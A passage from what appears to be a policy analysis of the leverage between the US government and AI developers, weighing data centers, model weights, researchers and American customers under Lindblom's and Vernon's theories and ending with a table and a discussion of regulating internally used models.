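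The federal government has also spared the industry some costs. The chip tariff exempts American data centers, and the June 2026 order on model testing was less demanding than its earlier drafts. Lindblom would predict both choices. But officials have usually justified their support for AI by citing the race with China and national security more than the need for jobs.

Critics think the companies encourage this dependence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research center on the social effects of AI, argues that firms present themselves as strategically vital to avoid "regulatory friction" (AI Now Institute's *Big tech enters the war business*). World leaders seem to regard them as vital. They invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to a G7 summit and treated them like peers, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026).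 Such dependence would come from what the models can do and could last even if investment fell.

The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence that concern for AI investment does not always restrain the government. While investment was booming, the administration announced a ban that could have cut Anthropic, a leading developer, off from its cloud suppliers. A few months later, it briefly required export licenses for the company's best models.

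Local politics can reverse Lindblom's mechanism, which assumes that voters will punish officials for losing an investment. Where residents worry more about electricity bills and water, they may punish officials who approve the investment and welcome a company's threat to build elsewhere. A government that wanted AI to develop more slowly would also find it easier to ignore a threat to build less, though it would still have to face shareholders and construction workers who had lost their jobs.

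### Assets that can move and assets that cannot

A developer's most valuable property, its model weights, is far easier to move than a building. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Officials cannot use the threat of seizure as Chile could with a mine, because an owner who loses one copy of the weights still has another. But the weights are useful only to someone with enough chips to run them, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports of both weights and chips.

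Researchers are mobile too, although moving to another country takes longer than resigning. Their freedom to leave limits the developer as well as the government.

Vernon's sunk-cost argument leaves out customers. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest when the companies entered because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. An AI developer that trained its models in Norway would still want to sell them to American businesses, and would have to obey American law to do so.

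| Asset | What limits its owner | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and grid connections | They cannot move and last for decades | Government, mainly states, towns and utilities |
| Chips already installed | They can move within the country, but need a license to go to many others | Government, for a few years |
| Investment not yet made | Little, apart from contracts and competition from rivals | Companies |
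| Long-term computing contracts | The developer owes the money even if it cannot release a model | Government |
| Model weights | They need chips, and officials can restrict their export | Companies, unless they want to move the weights abroad |
| Researchers | They can leave whenever they like | Researchers, and companies that keep their loyalty |
| American customers | They stay in the country when a developer leaves | Government |

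The classifications are inferences from the two theories, and some could change. If demand fell sharply, for example, threatening to cancel future investment would give companies much less leverage, because they would be canceling it anyway.

Data centers are mainly useful to a government that wants revenue. For control over model releases, access to American customers matters more, and the government can restrict that access whether or not companies have already spent money on data centers. This leverage is weakest over models that a developer trains and keeps for its own use, since it isn't selling them to customers. To control those models, officials would need a law that covers internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, and inspectors who could find out that the models exist.
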